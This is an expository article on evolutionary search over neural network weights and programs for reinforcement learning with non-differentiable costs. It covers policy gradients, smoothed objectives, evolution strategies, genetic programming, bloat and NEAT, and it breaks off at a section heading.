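# Evolutionary search over network weights and programs for reinforcement learning with non-differentiable costs

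## What reinforcement learning needs a gradient for, and which costs have none

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Most current systems learn by gradient descent. They estimate how a tiny change to each of the agent's adjustable numbers would affect the score, then shift those numbers slightly in the direction that improves it. Evolutionary search skips that calculation and instead produces many variants of an agent, runs each one, and keeps or combines those that score well. Engineers have applied it to the weights of neural networks and to the code of whole programs, in work going back to the 1960s.

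Evolutionary search is appealing for costs that gradient descent handles badly or not at all. A radio sensor should send few messages, a circuit should have few wires, and a control program should be short enough for someone to check by hand. These costs are all counts, which either stay the same or jump when a parameter changes, so they have no slope to follow. Gradient-based reinforcement learning can still handle many of them, because it can differentiate the probabilities of actions instead of the cost itself.

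The terms here follow Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal one, such as a fall or a finished game. The return is the total reward in an episode, often with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Evolutionary search ranks its candidates by fitness, which is usually the return minus any costs the designer adds.

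In most current work the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the amount the score changes per unit of change in that weight. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass by multiplying together the slopes of successive steps, so a single step with slope zero wipes out the contribution of everything that feeds into it. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that backpropagation alone is enough only when the score is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights. A return usually isn't, because the weights affect it through random choices, the physics of the world, and a reward rule that may be any piece of code.

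### The policy gradient formula

The policy gradient gets around this by making the policy random and differentiating only its probabilities. Write θ for the weights, π(a | s; θ) for the probability of action a in state s, and G for the return of an episode. The expected return is then

V(θ) = Σ P(episode; θ) · G(episode),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. The weights appear in P and nowhere else, because once an episode has happened its return is just a number. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, takes the derivation from there in two moves. The identity ∇P = P · ∇log P turns the gradient back into an average over episodes, which an agent can estimate by running some. Then log P splits into a sum of three parts: the log-probability of the starting state, those of the actions, and those of the environment's responses. Only the actions' part contains θ, so the other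 two vanish on differentiation, leaving

∇V(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

The update makes each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. Backpropagation still computes ∇log π, and the return only multiplies it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the theorem to Williams, who proved it for episodes in 1992, and independently to Sutton and colleagues.

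Averaging the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action gives the gradient of the expected reward without differentiating the cost, so it works even when the cost depends on a count of messages. Suppose an agent sends a message with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is its only weight, and each message reduces the reward by 0.2. At w = 0 it sends half the time. When it sends, the reward is −0.2 and the slope of log p is 0.5, so their product is −0.1. When it stays silent, the reward is zero, so the product is also zero. The average is −0.05. Differentiating the expected reward, −0.2p, directly gives the same slope, −0.2 · p(1 − p) = −0.05.

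So a non-differentiable reward is not an obstacle by itself. Bista lists packet-level network emulators, physical robots and non-differentiable verification rules among the reward sources that the same estimator can use, and Schulman and colleagues make the same point about discontinuous rewards and dynamics. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that the formula gives a local direction with no guarantee of reaching the best policy, but this limitation applies to smooth rewards as well.

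Deterministic policy gradient methods, which Murphy also covers, have no random action whose log-probability they could differentiate. Instead, they train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from a state and an action, and then differentiate its prediction with respect to the action. The gradient again comes from a network rather than from the reward. These methods require continuous actions, such as a torque, because they can't differentiate with respect to a discrete choice such as "send or stay silent".

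### Policies that have no slope

The policy gradient formula does need ∇log π, which some policies cannot provide. Murphy gives programs and if-then branches as examples that gradient descent cannot train. For example, a delivery robot might have a rule to return to its charger if its battery is below 20%. Raising the threshold to 20.1% doesn't change the robot's behaviour unless a battery reading falls between the two values. Replacing "below" with "above" changes nearly all of its behaviour, and there is no intermediate step between the two words. Integer weights raise a milder form of the same difficulty, because a weight that can only be 3 or 4 cannot change by an infinitesimal amount.

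Hard thresholds inside a neural network are the easiest of these cases to handle. A unit that outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise is flat everywhere except at the jump, so backpropagation multiplies by zero and learning stops. If the threshold is at the end of the network, where it picks the action, the solution is again to choose the action at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly. Schulman and colleagues show that the same method works in the interior, since the weights need a differentiable path only as far as the next random choice. However, the variance of the gradient estimate then grows, often linearly, with the number of random quantities.

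Many practitioners train networks with hard thresholds using the straight-through estimator, which runs the network with its thresholds but backpropagates as if each were the identity function. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation (2013)* traces the method to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The resulting gradient is biased. It has the right sign with one layer of such units, but this isn't guaranteed with more layers. How much this matters varies with the network. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks (2026)*, test accuracy stayed below roughly 93% with the identity version in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98% with a different estimator there and straight-through kept at the output. Since networks with hard thresholds can be trained this way, they are a fairly weak reason to use evolutionary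 search. Programs are a stronger reason, because swapping one instruction for another gives no slope to approximate.

### Costs on structure

Suppose the policy is smooth, but the designer wants a small network and adds a penalty of 0.001 for each connection. The penalty for a network with 1,000 connections is then 1.0 in every episode, whatever the agent does.

Subtracting that 1.0 connection charge from the return has no effect on the policy gradient. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. The average of ∇log π is therefore 0, and so is the average of any constant multiplied by it. Practitioners use this fact when they subtract a "baseline" from the return to reduce noise. Schulman and colleagues' general theorem has a second term for costs that depend on the weights directly, without passing through a random choice. This term adds the cost's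 own derivative, which for a count of connections is zero wherever it exists. The charge therefore drops out of both terms and has no effect on gradient descent. The same reasoning applies to program length.

This problem is more serious than high variance because more data will not fix it. One workaround is to penalise a smooth substitute, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, though one weight of 3.0 then receives the same penalty as thirty weights of 0.1. Another is to make the structure itself random, with each connection present or absent according to an adjustable probability. The count then depends on a random choice, so the policy gradient formula applies to it again. Both workarounds require the designer to decide in advance which structures are possible. Evolutionary search can instead delete a connection, or a line of code, and test whether fitness improves.

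### Costs on a whole episode

Other costs do depend on the agent's actions but are defined over a whole run, not at each step. A battery, for example, may have a limit on peak power, the highest power drawn at any point in the run. A walking robot's efficiency is usually measured by its cost of transport, which is the energy it uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance it travels. The effect of an extra joule on that ratio depends on how far the robot travels in total.

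The policy gradient can take either of these as a single reward at the end of the episode, since G in the formula may be any number computed from the episode. But it can then no longer assign credit to individual steps. Murphy explains that each action is usually weighted only by the rewards from that step onwards, because it cannot influence earlier rewards, and that this removes a lot of noise. For example, if an episode's three steps draw 2, 9 and 3 watts and the cost is the sum, the weights on the three actions are −14, −12 and −3, so the last action is not penalized for the 9-watt draw before it. If the cost is the peak, all three actions get −9, including the one after the 9-watt draw. The gradient estimate is still correct on average over many episodes, but in any one episode, as Bista notes, a lucky or unlucky return moves many action probabilities the same way.

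Discounting makes the problem worse by shrinking costs that arrive late. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a final cost after 1,000 steps enters the first action's return at about 0.00004 of its size. For that cost to influence early actions, the designer has to remove the discount or set the factor very close to 1.

Some of the lost credit can be recovered by dividing the cost among the steps. A peak equals the sum of the increases in the running maximum, here 2, 7 and 0, and assigning each increase to the step that caused it changes the weights to −9, −7 and 0. The agent then needs the running maximum among its inputs, because the same power draw can add to the cost before a surge but not after it. A ratio can also be split into running changes, but it is unstable near the start, when the robot has hardly moved and the denominator is close to zero. Episode-level costs therefore slow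 policy-gradient learning but don't prevent it, and the size of the slowdown depends on the length of the episode and on whether a good decomposition is known.

### The smoothed objective

For a flat or broken fitness function, the most useful device is to average it over random changes to the weights. Let F(θ) be the fitness of a policy with weights θ, let ε be a random vector from the standard normal distribution, and let σ set the size of the noise. The smoothed objective is

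J(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ].

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes J as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective F. The blur gives J a gradient even where F jumps.

For example, suppose an agent has one adjustable number, a threshold θ, and sends a message at a cost of 0.2 whenever its reading exceeds θ. If we ignore the message's value, the fitness F is minus the cost. For a reading of 0.6, F is −0.2 when θ is below 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The agent sends the message at θ = 0.5, and also at 0.49 and 0.51, so the slope at 0.5 is zero and gradient descent leaves θ unchanged.

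Now add noise with σ = 0.1. The agent sends if 0.5 + 0.1ε is below 0.6, that is, if ε is below 1, and a standard normal variable falls below 1 with probability 0.841. In general

J(θ) = −0.2 · Φ((0.6 − θ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At θ = 0.5 this gives −0.168. Its slope is 0.2/σ times the height of the bell curve at 1, or 2 × 0.242 = 0.484. The slope is positive, so a higher threshold is better, and two steps of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 carry θ from 0.5 to 0.548 and then to 0.618, where the agent falls silent. An evolution strategy estimates this slope from the scores of randomly perturbed copies, without ever having the formula for J.

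Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use the same step function in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* to show how differentiating through a simulator can fail. A differentiable simulator is a physics program that returns exact slopes of its own outputs. If one adds noise to the threshold many times and averages the slopes the simulator returns, every sample is zero and so is the average. Because the samples are identical, the estimate looks reliable even though it is wrong. An estimate built from the values of F does not have this bias. Contact and collision often produce such jumps in robotics. Whether bias is the main problem in practice is less settled. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, got strong results on robot control tasks by weighting the two kinds of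 estimate according to their variance at each step, without explicitly searching for discontinuities.

The usefulness of the gradient depends heavily on the size of the noise. With σ = 0.02, a perturbed threshold clears 0.6 only about once in 3.5 million draws, and the slope shrinks to 0.000015, too small to detect with any practical number of trials. With σ = 1, the slope is 0.079, but J averages over such widely spread thresholds that it is a poor measure of the policy at 0.5. Smoothing also changes which policy scores best. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, a ball should strike a pivoting bar as effectively as possible. Following the exact gradient moves the ball towards the edge of the bar until it misses altogether. The smoothed objective has its optimum safely inside the edge, because some noisy throws near the edge miss.

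Gaussian noise does not help with every cost that is a count. If it is added to all the weights of a network, then with probability 1 none of them is exactly zero, so the number of non-zero weights is the same for every perturbed copy and J is as flat as F was. A structural cost needs changes that can remove something, such as a cutoff below which a weight counts as absent or a mutation that deletes connections. Smoothing also works with distributions other than the Gaussian. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) define the smoothed objective for any distribution over candidates whose own parameters vary smoothly, without requiring the fitness to be differentiable. They also used evolution strategies to train a language model that computes only in integers.

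### Noise in the weights and noise in the actions

The policy gradient also smooths its objective, using random actions. For one reading and one decision, the two approaches can match exactly. If θ stays fixed at 0.5 but noise in the comparison makes the agent send with probability 0.841, the expected cost is again 0.168 and the slope is again 0.484.

Action noise and weight noise differ over a whole episode. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) states the difference formally. Action noise is drawn afresh at every step, while weight noise is drawn once at the start of an episode and then stays fixed. If the agent gets ten readings of 0.6 in a row, with weight noise it sends all ten messages with probability 0.841 and none otherwise. With action noise it also sends 8.41 messages on average, but it sends all ten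 in only 18% of episodes and almost never sends none. The two smoothed objectives are therefore identical for a cost that adds up over messages, but not for a cost on the whole episode. For example, if the radio channel jams when all ten messages go out, it jams in 84% of episodes with weight noise and 18% with action noise.

Montenegro and colleagues observe that engineers commonly switch off the noise before deploying a trained policy, because random behaviour conflicts with requirements for safety and traceability. Without noise, the agent at θ = 0.5 sends all ten messages and jams the channel every time, although it behaved differently in most of its training episodes under action noise.

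Weight noise also works with policies that are not differentiable. Standard policy gradient methods, as *Efficient Sample Reuse in Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (2013)* notes, differentiate the policy with respect to its parameters. With weight noise, the only derivative needed is that of the noise distribution, which is known exactly, so the policy can be deterministic and contain many hard thresholds. Costs based on a peak or a ratio need no special treatment either, because the method uses only one score per episode. Salimans and colleagues argue that its estimates have lower variance than those of standard policy gradient methods when episodes are long and actions have lasting effects.

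That single score is also the method's main weakness. Suppose an agent sends ten messages in an episode and only the fifth is wasteful. A learner using action noise can compare episodes in which the agent sent that message with episodes in which it did not, and attribute the cost to that step. A learner using weight noise receives only the total for each episode and must infer from many totals which weights caused the cost, even if the environment reports each message's cost when it is sent.

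## 1960s to 1990s: the first searches over parameters and programs

*Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) traces evolutionary computation to three groups in the 1960s. Lawrence Fogel in San Diego evolved small symbol-processing machines, John Holland in Ann Arbor evolved strings of bits, and students at the Technical University of Berlin evolved the shapes of objects in a wind tunnel. All three groups scored finished candidates by trying them out, so they needed no formula for the score.

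### Fogel's finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is a simple program with a limited number of internal states. For each state and input symbol, a table lists the output symbol and the next state. Fogel thought intelligent behaviour required prediction, so he fed these machines a sequence of symbols and scored them on how often they correctly predicted the next one.

The lecture slides *Evolutionary Programming* summarise the experiments from the 1966 book by Fogel, Owens and Walsh. The search started from identical five-state machines. In each round, three parents each produced one offspring by a random mutation, such as adding or deleting a state or redirecting a transition. The search then ran the same test on all six machines and kept the best three. One run on the repeating pattern 101110011101 produced perfect predictors after 19 symbols.

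The machines in these first runs grew to between eight and ten states. Without a penalty for size, a machine could store the sequence it had seen. Fogel's group therefore subtracted 0.01 from the score for each state, so an extra state had to raise accuracy by more than one percentage point to improve the score. The resulting machines had far fewer states and predicted noticeably worse only near the start. This is an early example of a non-differentiable penalty on structure, and selection needed no special method to handle it.

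Another experiment used a sequence with a 1 at every prime position and a 0 elsewhere. The machines scored well and ended up with very few states, mostly because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Only 168 of the first 1,000 whole numbers are prime, so a one-state machine that always outputs 0 is right 83% of the time. The experimenters then changed the score so that a correct 1 earned one point for each 0 before it. After that change, the machines learned to reject multiples of 2 and 3.

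### Evolution strategies in the wind tunnel

Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert, students in Berlin, wanted to find shapes with low drag. In June 1964 they tested their method on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. The best shape was known to be flat, so they could check the answer. Beyer and Schwefel describe the method as two rules. The first was to change all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. The second was to keep the new setting if it was no worse than the old one, and otherwise go back. In the noisy wind tunnel, this worked better than adjusting one variable at a time or estimating a gradient from discrete steps.

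The group later designed a nozzle for hot water that partly turns to steam as it flows through. The variables were the nozzle's diameters at fixed distances along its length, and mutations could also duplicate or delete a section. This let the search change the number of variables, which gradient descent on a fixed list of numbers cannot do. The search found a strange shape that was still the best one known in 2002, and engineers took some time to understand why it worked.

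The two rules became known as the (1+1) evolution strategy, because one parent competes with one offspring. Schwefel found in 1965 that the strategy could get stuck if the variables moved in discrete steps, since every neighbouring setting might be worse and larger jumps were too unlikely. This led to continuous variables with Gaussian noise. For a parent x, the offspring is

x′ = x + σz,

where z is a vector of standard normal random numbers and σ, the step size, sets how far the offspring usually lands from its parent. The smoothed objective uses the same kind of noise, but the (1+1) strategy doesn't estimate a slope from it. It only asks whether x′ is at least as good as x.

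### The one-fifth rule on a small example

Progress depends heavily on σ. On a smooth function, almost half of very small steps improve the result, but only slightly. Very large steps almost always overshoot. Rechenberg calculated which success rate gives the fastest progress on two test functions with many variables, and got about 0.27 for a bowl and 0.184 for a narrow corridor. He chose one fifth as a compromise. The rule is to count successes over a block of trials, then divide σ by a factor a if more than a fifth succeeded and multiply it by a if fewer did. Schwefel recommended a value of a between 0.85 and 1, with as many trials per block as there are variables when there are at least 30 variables.

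For example, suppose a controller has two weights and its cost is the sum of their squares, so the best setting is (0, 0). The search starts with σ = 1 at (3, 4), where the cost is 25. To keep the example short, each block has five trials and a is 0.85.

| Trial | Random step | Offspring | Cost | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1.2) | (3.5, 2.8) | 20.09 | yes |
| 2 | (1.1, 0.3) | (4.6, 3.1) | 30.77 | no |
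| 3 | (−0.8, −0.4) | (2.7, 2.4) | 13.05 | yes |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.9) | (2.9, 3.3) | 19.30 | no |
| 5 | (−1.5, 0.6) | (1.2, 3.0) | 10.44 | yes |

Three of the five trials succeeded, well over a fifth, so σ rises to 1/0.85 = 1.18. If the search later reaches (0.3, 0.1), where the cost is 0.10, with σ still at 1.18, only about 3% of offspring land closer to the best setting. Most blocks then contain no success, and the rule multiplies σ by 0.85 after each of these. After seven such cuts σ is 0.38, about 22% of offspring are improvements, and the search can make progress again. With a fixed σ, the success rate would keep falling as the search got closer to the best setting.

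The (1+1) strategy can also cross flat regions, because it keeps an offspring that ties with its parent. In the earlier example, the agent sends a costly message whenever a reading of 0.6 exceeds its threshold, so every threshold below 0.6 gets the same score. A search that starts at 0.5 therefore moves at random until an offspring lands above 0.6, and then rejects any offspring that falls back below it.

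The one-fifth rule is less dependable. Beyer and Schwefel warn that the rule can make the search stall too early if fewer than a fifth of even very small steps are improvements. This may happen on a sharp ridge, where the rule keeps shrinking σ although smaller steps don't help. Scale is also a problem because, in Rechenberg's analysis, progress per trial is inversely proportional to the number of variables. Ten times as many weights therefore need roughly ten times as many trials.

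### Populations and recombination

Schwefel later extended the method to several parents and many offspring, which computers could test in parallel. In these versions each candidate carries its own step size σ, which mutates before the candidate's other numbers. A common formula is σ′ = σ · exp(τN), where N is a standard normal number and τ is about 1/√n for n variables. With 100 variables, a typical mutation changes σ by about 10%. A candidate with a bad σ tends to produce poor offspring, so selection adjusts the step sizes without a separate rule.

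Many evolution strategies also average the best offspring to form the next parent. Averaging preserves the helpful parts of their mutations, which point in roughly the same direction, and partly cancels the harmful parts, which point in unrelated directions. With 25 offspring, it can shrink the harmful parts by a factor of up to five, the square root of 25, so the search can take larger steps.

Holland's genetic algorithm relies more on recombination. It usually represents a candidate as a string of bits, favors fitter candidates as parents, cuts two parents at the same random place and swaps the ends. If the parents are 110010 and 001111 and the cut comes after the third bit, the children are 110111 and 001010. Occasional mutations flip single bits.

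Holland and his followers explained the benefit of crossover with the building block hypothesis, which holds that crossover combines good pieces from different parents. Beyer and Schwefel report that researchers found it surprisingly hard to find test functions that supported it. Jansen and Wegener constructed one in 2001, but it was artificial. Beyer proposed instead that recombination mainly preserves what the parents have in common. In the example, the parents agree only on the fifth bit, which is 1, and both children keep it. Features shared by several selected parents are more likely to be useful than features found in only one.

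*The Genesys System* used the same genetic algorithm to evolve two kinds of policy for simulated ants, finite-state machines in some runs and neural networks in others. The ants had to follow a crooked, broken trail on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of them followed the trail nearly perfectly.

### Levin's universal search

A general programming language can express any policy that a computer can run, unlike a transition table or a network of fixed size. Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff had used a universal computer to define the complexity of data. The mathematician Leonid Levin recalls being excited by their work and realising that a similar construction gives, for any search problem, an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor.

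Levin's search tries every program, but gives short ones more time. Suppose each program p is a string of l(p) bits and no program is the beginning of another. A series of coin flips then produces p with probability 2^(−l(p)), which serves as the program's prior probability. In a round with a budget of t steps, the search runs each program for t · 2^(−l(p)) steps. The total is at most t steps, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. If no program has produced an answer that passes the test, the search doubles t and starts again.

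Let q be a program that solves the problem in T steps, and let V be the time needed to check its answer. q has enough time once the budget t reaches 2^(l(q)) · (T + V). The blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* derives the same bound. The last budget is less than twice this amount, and all the rounds together take less than twice the last budget, so the total is less than 4 · 2^(l(q)) · (T + V). Because the factor 2^(l(q)) depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, even the fastest program for a whole class of problems is at most a constant factor faster than Levin's search.

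The constant is enormous. On a computer that runs a billion steps per second, the search takes about one second to reach a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps. A 50-bit program that needs the same number of steps takes about 36 years, and every further bit doubles the time. Hutter's *The fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems* reduced the constant to 5, plus lower-order terms. His algorithm divides its time between running programs and searching for proofs that programs are correct and fast enough. The lower-order terms include the time to find such a proof, so this method is also impractical.

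Levin's search penalizes length, because one more bit delays a program as much as doubling its running time does. Researchers later applied the search to neural networks with a penalty on connections. For learning a policy, though, it ignores how close a failed program came to passing. If the test is whether an ant eats all 89 pieces of food on a trail, a program that eats 88 fails just like one that eats none. Evolutionary search would try variants of the better program first, but Levin's search doesn't.

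### Koza's genetic programming

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, popularised evolving whole programs with his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. He represented each program as a tree whose inner nodes are functions, such as a test or a sequence of two actions, and whose leaves are inputs, constants or actions.

One of his examples was an ant on the Santa Fe trail, which has 89 food pellets on a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges are joined. The ant can see only the square in front of it. Its actions are `move`, `left` and `right`, and each takes one time step. The function `if-food-ahead(A, B)` runs A if there is food on the next square and B otherwise, while `progn2` and `progn3` run two or three subtrees in order. The whole program repeats until time runs out, and its fitness is the number of pellets eaten.

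Koza used a population of 500 programs and up to 51 generations. A run starts with random trees of various shapes and sizes. The system tests each one in a set of situations called fitness cases. The ant has one case, the trail, while a robot controller might have to start from several positions. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. Most of the next generation typically comes from subtree crossover, which replaces a randomly chosen subtree of one parent with a random one from the other. Mutation replaces a subtree with a new random one.

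For example, let the first parent be

`if-food-ahead(move, right)`.

This ant follows an unbroken trail and gets round corners by turning right until it sees food, but at a gap it turns on the spot for ever. Let the second parent be

`progn3(right, if-food-ahead(move, left), move)`.

This one checks the square to its right, turns back if there is nothing there, and steps forward. It can cross gaps, but takes three time steps for every square of a straight trail. If crossover replaces the `right` in the first parent with the whole second parent, the child is

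`if-food-ahead(move, progn3(right, if-food-ahead(move, left), move))`.

Crossover has combined two useful behaviours in the child, which takes one step per square while there is food ahead and can cross straight gaps. However, it walks past left-hand corners, which the first parent could handle. We can find out whether the child is better overall only by testing it on the trail.

Genetic programming did not solve the Santa Fe trail problem much more efficiently than random search. *Solving the artificial ant on the Santa Fe trail problem* (2007) describes an algorithm that enumerates all small trees and uses them to make subroutines for genetic programming. The algorithm needed 20,696 evaluations, a seventh of the best earlier published figure. By comparison, one full run with Koza's settings takes 25,500 evaluations and may fail.

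Part of the difficulty was the fitness function. Langdon and Poli (1998) required the ant to follow the trail in roughly the right order and to find food quickly. With this change, a simple genetic programming system did about three times better. They also tried adding the ant's speed to the fitness, either as a term in a sum or as a separate objective.

### Why programs resist gradients

Changing one symbol can change a program's behaviour completely, as with the delivery robot's charging rule. If the `move` in `if-food-ahead(move, right)` becomes `left`, the ant never leaves its square and eats nothing. If the `right` becomes `move` instead, the ant walks in a straight line until time runs out.

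Such jumps leave gradient descent with no slope to follow, and they weaken direct search too. Evolution strategies rely on what Rechenberg called strong causality, meaning that small changes to a candidate usually cause small changes in fitness. With continuous weights, a search that fails too often can keep reducing σ. Beyer and Schwefel point out that discrete problems have a smallest possible move, which for a program is a change of one symbol. If most such changes break the program, the one-fifth rule can't fix this by making mutations smaller. Averaging the fitness over random edits, as the smoothed objective does for weights, mostly averages over broken programs.

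Genetic programming works to the extent that some edits change a program's behavior less than others. A change inside a rarely used branch affects only a few situations, and crossover inserts code that has already been useful in another program. Much later, researchers began using language models to propose edits that are more likely to make sense.

### Bloat and the length penalty

From the early 1990s, researchers noticed that after some generations programs often began to grow rapidly without getting fitter, which they called bloat. Bloat makes programs slow to run and hard to read, and without a size limit program trees can grow to a million nodes.

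A simple count explains much of it. In the program

`if-food-ahead(if-food-ahead(move, X), right)`,

the inner test comes straight after the outer one has found food, so the subtree X never runs. Whatever X contains, the ant behaves exactly as it would with `if-food-ahead(move, right)`. With the ant's functions and actions, X can be one of 3 trees with one node, 18 trees with three nodes or 216 trees with five nodes. There are many more long versions of the same behaviour than short ones.

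Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, argued that programs grow because there are more long programs than short ones with the same behaviour. Once a search has found a good behaviour and rarely improves on it, most of the new programs it keeps are other versions of that behaviour, and most of those are longer. They compared runs on the Santa Fe trail with and without selection for fitness and found that the selection caused the growth.

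Langdon (1998) found a second cause of bloat by using a mutation that favoured neither longer nor shorter programs. Bloat disappeared in methods that improve a single program at a time, but it remained when a population of programs competed. His explanation is that longer programs are usually more likely to have offspring as good as themselves. For example, if X has 50 nodes, the program above has 54, so about 93% of random crossover points fall inside X, where they do no harm.

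The usual remedy is to charge for length, as Fogel's group had charged for states. If f is a program's original fitness and l its number of nodes, selection uses

f − c · l,

where the constant c sets the price of a node. A policy gradient would ignore this charge, like the one for connections, but selection compares programs of different lengths, so the charge affects which of them survive.

The value of c is difficult to choose. Suppose one program has 100 nodes and eats 80 pellets, while another is a single `move` that eats 3. At c = 0.01 the scores are 79 and 2.99, so selection favors the useful program. At c = 1 they are −20 and 2, so the population would fill with programs that do almost nothing. But if c is too small, bloat continues.

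One solution is to recalculate c in every generation. If a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its adjusted fitness, the average length changes in proportion to the covariance between length and adjusted fitness. Subtree crossover by itself doesn't change the average length. To keep the length steady, the covariance has to be zero:

Cov(l, f − c · l) = Cov(l, f) − c · Var(l) = 0,

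which gives c = Cov(l, f)/Var(l). This is the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from length. If each additional node goes with 0.05 more pellets on average, the charge is 0.05 pellets per node. The designer still has to decide how long the programs should be, since the formula only keeps their average length where it is.

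## 1989 to 2012: evolving neural networks for control

The weights of a neural network can change by small amounts, so they suit direct search better than program code does. In the late 1980s, researchers began to evolve these weights, an approach they called neuroevolution. Much of this work dealt with control problems in which the agent can't observe everything it needs to know. The usual reinforcement learning methods of the time often failed on these problems.

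### Hidden state and the pole balancing test

Most of those methods were value-based. A value-based agent learns to predict the return that follows each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted return. Suppose it has to balance a pole on a cart and sees the pole leaning two degrees to the right. If the pole is falling, the agent should push the cart hard to the right to get underneath it, but if the pole is already swinging back up, the same push would throw it over to the left. An agent that observes only the angle can't tell these cases apart, so it learns one prediction for each action that averages over both.

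The designer can add the previous angle to the inputs, which is enough to work out the speed, but this requires knowing in advance how much history the task needs. A recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back to itself at the next time step, so it can keep the history it needs. Backpropagation had trouble training such networks because gradients tend to vanish as they pass back through many time steps. Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008), in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*, point out that evolution avoids this problem because it only runs each network and scores the result.

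The standard test was to balance two poles, one a metre long and the other 10 centimetres, hinged to a cart on a 4.8-metre track. Every 0.02 seconds, the network applied a force of up to 10 newtons to the cart, to the left or right. The attempt ended when a pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart left the track. Fitness was the number of time steps the attempt lasted, and a network solved the task if it lasted 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time. In the harder version, the network received the positions of the cart and poles but not their speeds.

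A network can sometimes pass this test by shaking the cart quickly back and forth, without ever working out the speeds. In 1996 Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt therefore introduced a second fitness function over 1,000 steps:

0.1 · t/1000 + 0.9 · 0.75/S,

where t is the number of steps survived and S adds up, over the last 100 steps, the sizes of the cart's position and speed and of the long pole's angle and angular speed. The second term is zero if a pole falls in the first 100 steps. This is a cost on the whole episode, like cost of transport.

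### NEAT: growing a network

Some early systems evolved the connections of a network as well as its weights, but crossover often damaged the offspring because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. If one parent lists its hidden units as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A, a cut after the first unit gives the child A, B, A, which lacks C. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Montana and Davis described this problem of "competing conventions" in 1989. It gets worse when the parents also have different connections.

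Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, used a numbering scheme to solve the problem of matching connections between parent networks. In their method, NEAT, a network is a list of connections, each with a weight, an on/off switch and a historical marking. The marking is a serial number that the connection receives when a mutation first creates it, and all descendants inherit it. Crossover lines up the two parents' connections by number, so it doesn't require analysing what the networks compute. Where both parents have a connection, the child takes either version at random, and it takes the unmatched connections from the fitter parent.

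NEAT's mutations change weights, add a connection, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. To insert a unit, NEAT disables the old connection, gives the connection into the new unit a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight. The network's behaviour therefore changes only slightly at first, in line with Rechenberg's strong causality.

New structure still tends to lower fitness until its weights have adapted, so NEAT protects it by dividing the population into species. The distance between two networks is

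δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W,

where D counts the unmatched connections within the range of the other network's serial numbers, E counts those beyond it, and W is the average weight difference between matching connections. N is the size of the larger network, or simply 1 if both have fewer than 20 connections. In most experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1, c₃ was 0.4, and networks more than 3.0 apart belonged to different species. Two small networks with three unmatched connections and an average weight difference of 0.6 have a distance of 3.24, so they don't compete directly.

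NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. It gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of its networks' adjusted fitnesses, which equals the species' average fitness before the adjustment. A new species of five networks therefore gets as many offspring as an established species of a hundred with the same average.

NEAT starts every network with no hidden units, and larger networks survive only if they compete successfully. Stanley and Miikkulainen prefer this to penalizing size because it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. When the networks received the speeds as inputs, NEAT's solutions to the two-pole task had between zero and four hidden units, while the fixed designs had ten. But starting small doesn't guarantee the smallest network. On exclusive-or, a logic function that needs one hidden unit, NEAT used 2.35 on average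 and found the smallest network in only 22 of 100 runs. A designer who needs to limit the number of connections would still have to include a penalty for them in the fitness.

Stanley and Miikkulainen measured what each part of NEAT contributed by removing the parts in turn, using the version of the task with speeds. The complete method needed 3,600 evaluations on average, where one evaluation is one network's attempt at the task. Without crossover it needed 5,557. Starting from random structures, it needed 23,033, and also removing the species raised this to 25,600, with a quarter of the runs failing. With growth switched off and ten hidden units from the start, 80% of runs failed. This last result mainly concerns NEAT's own settings, because ESP, a method that keeps a separate population for each hidden unit, needed only 3,800 evaluations with ten fixed hidden units.

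### CoSyNE: evolving each weight separately

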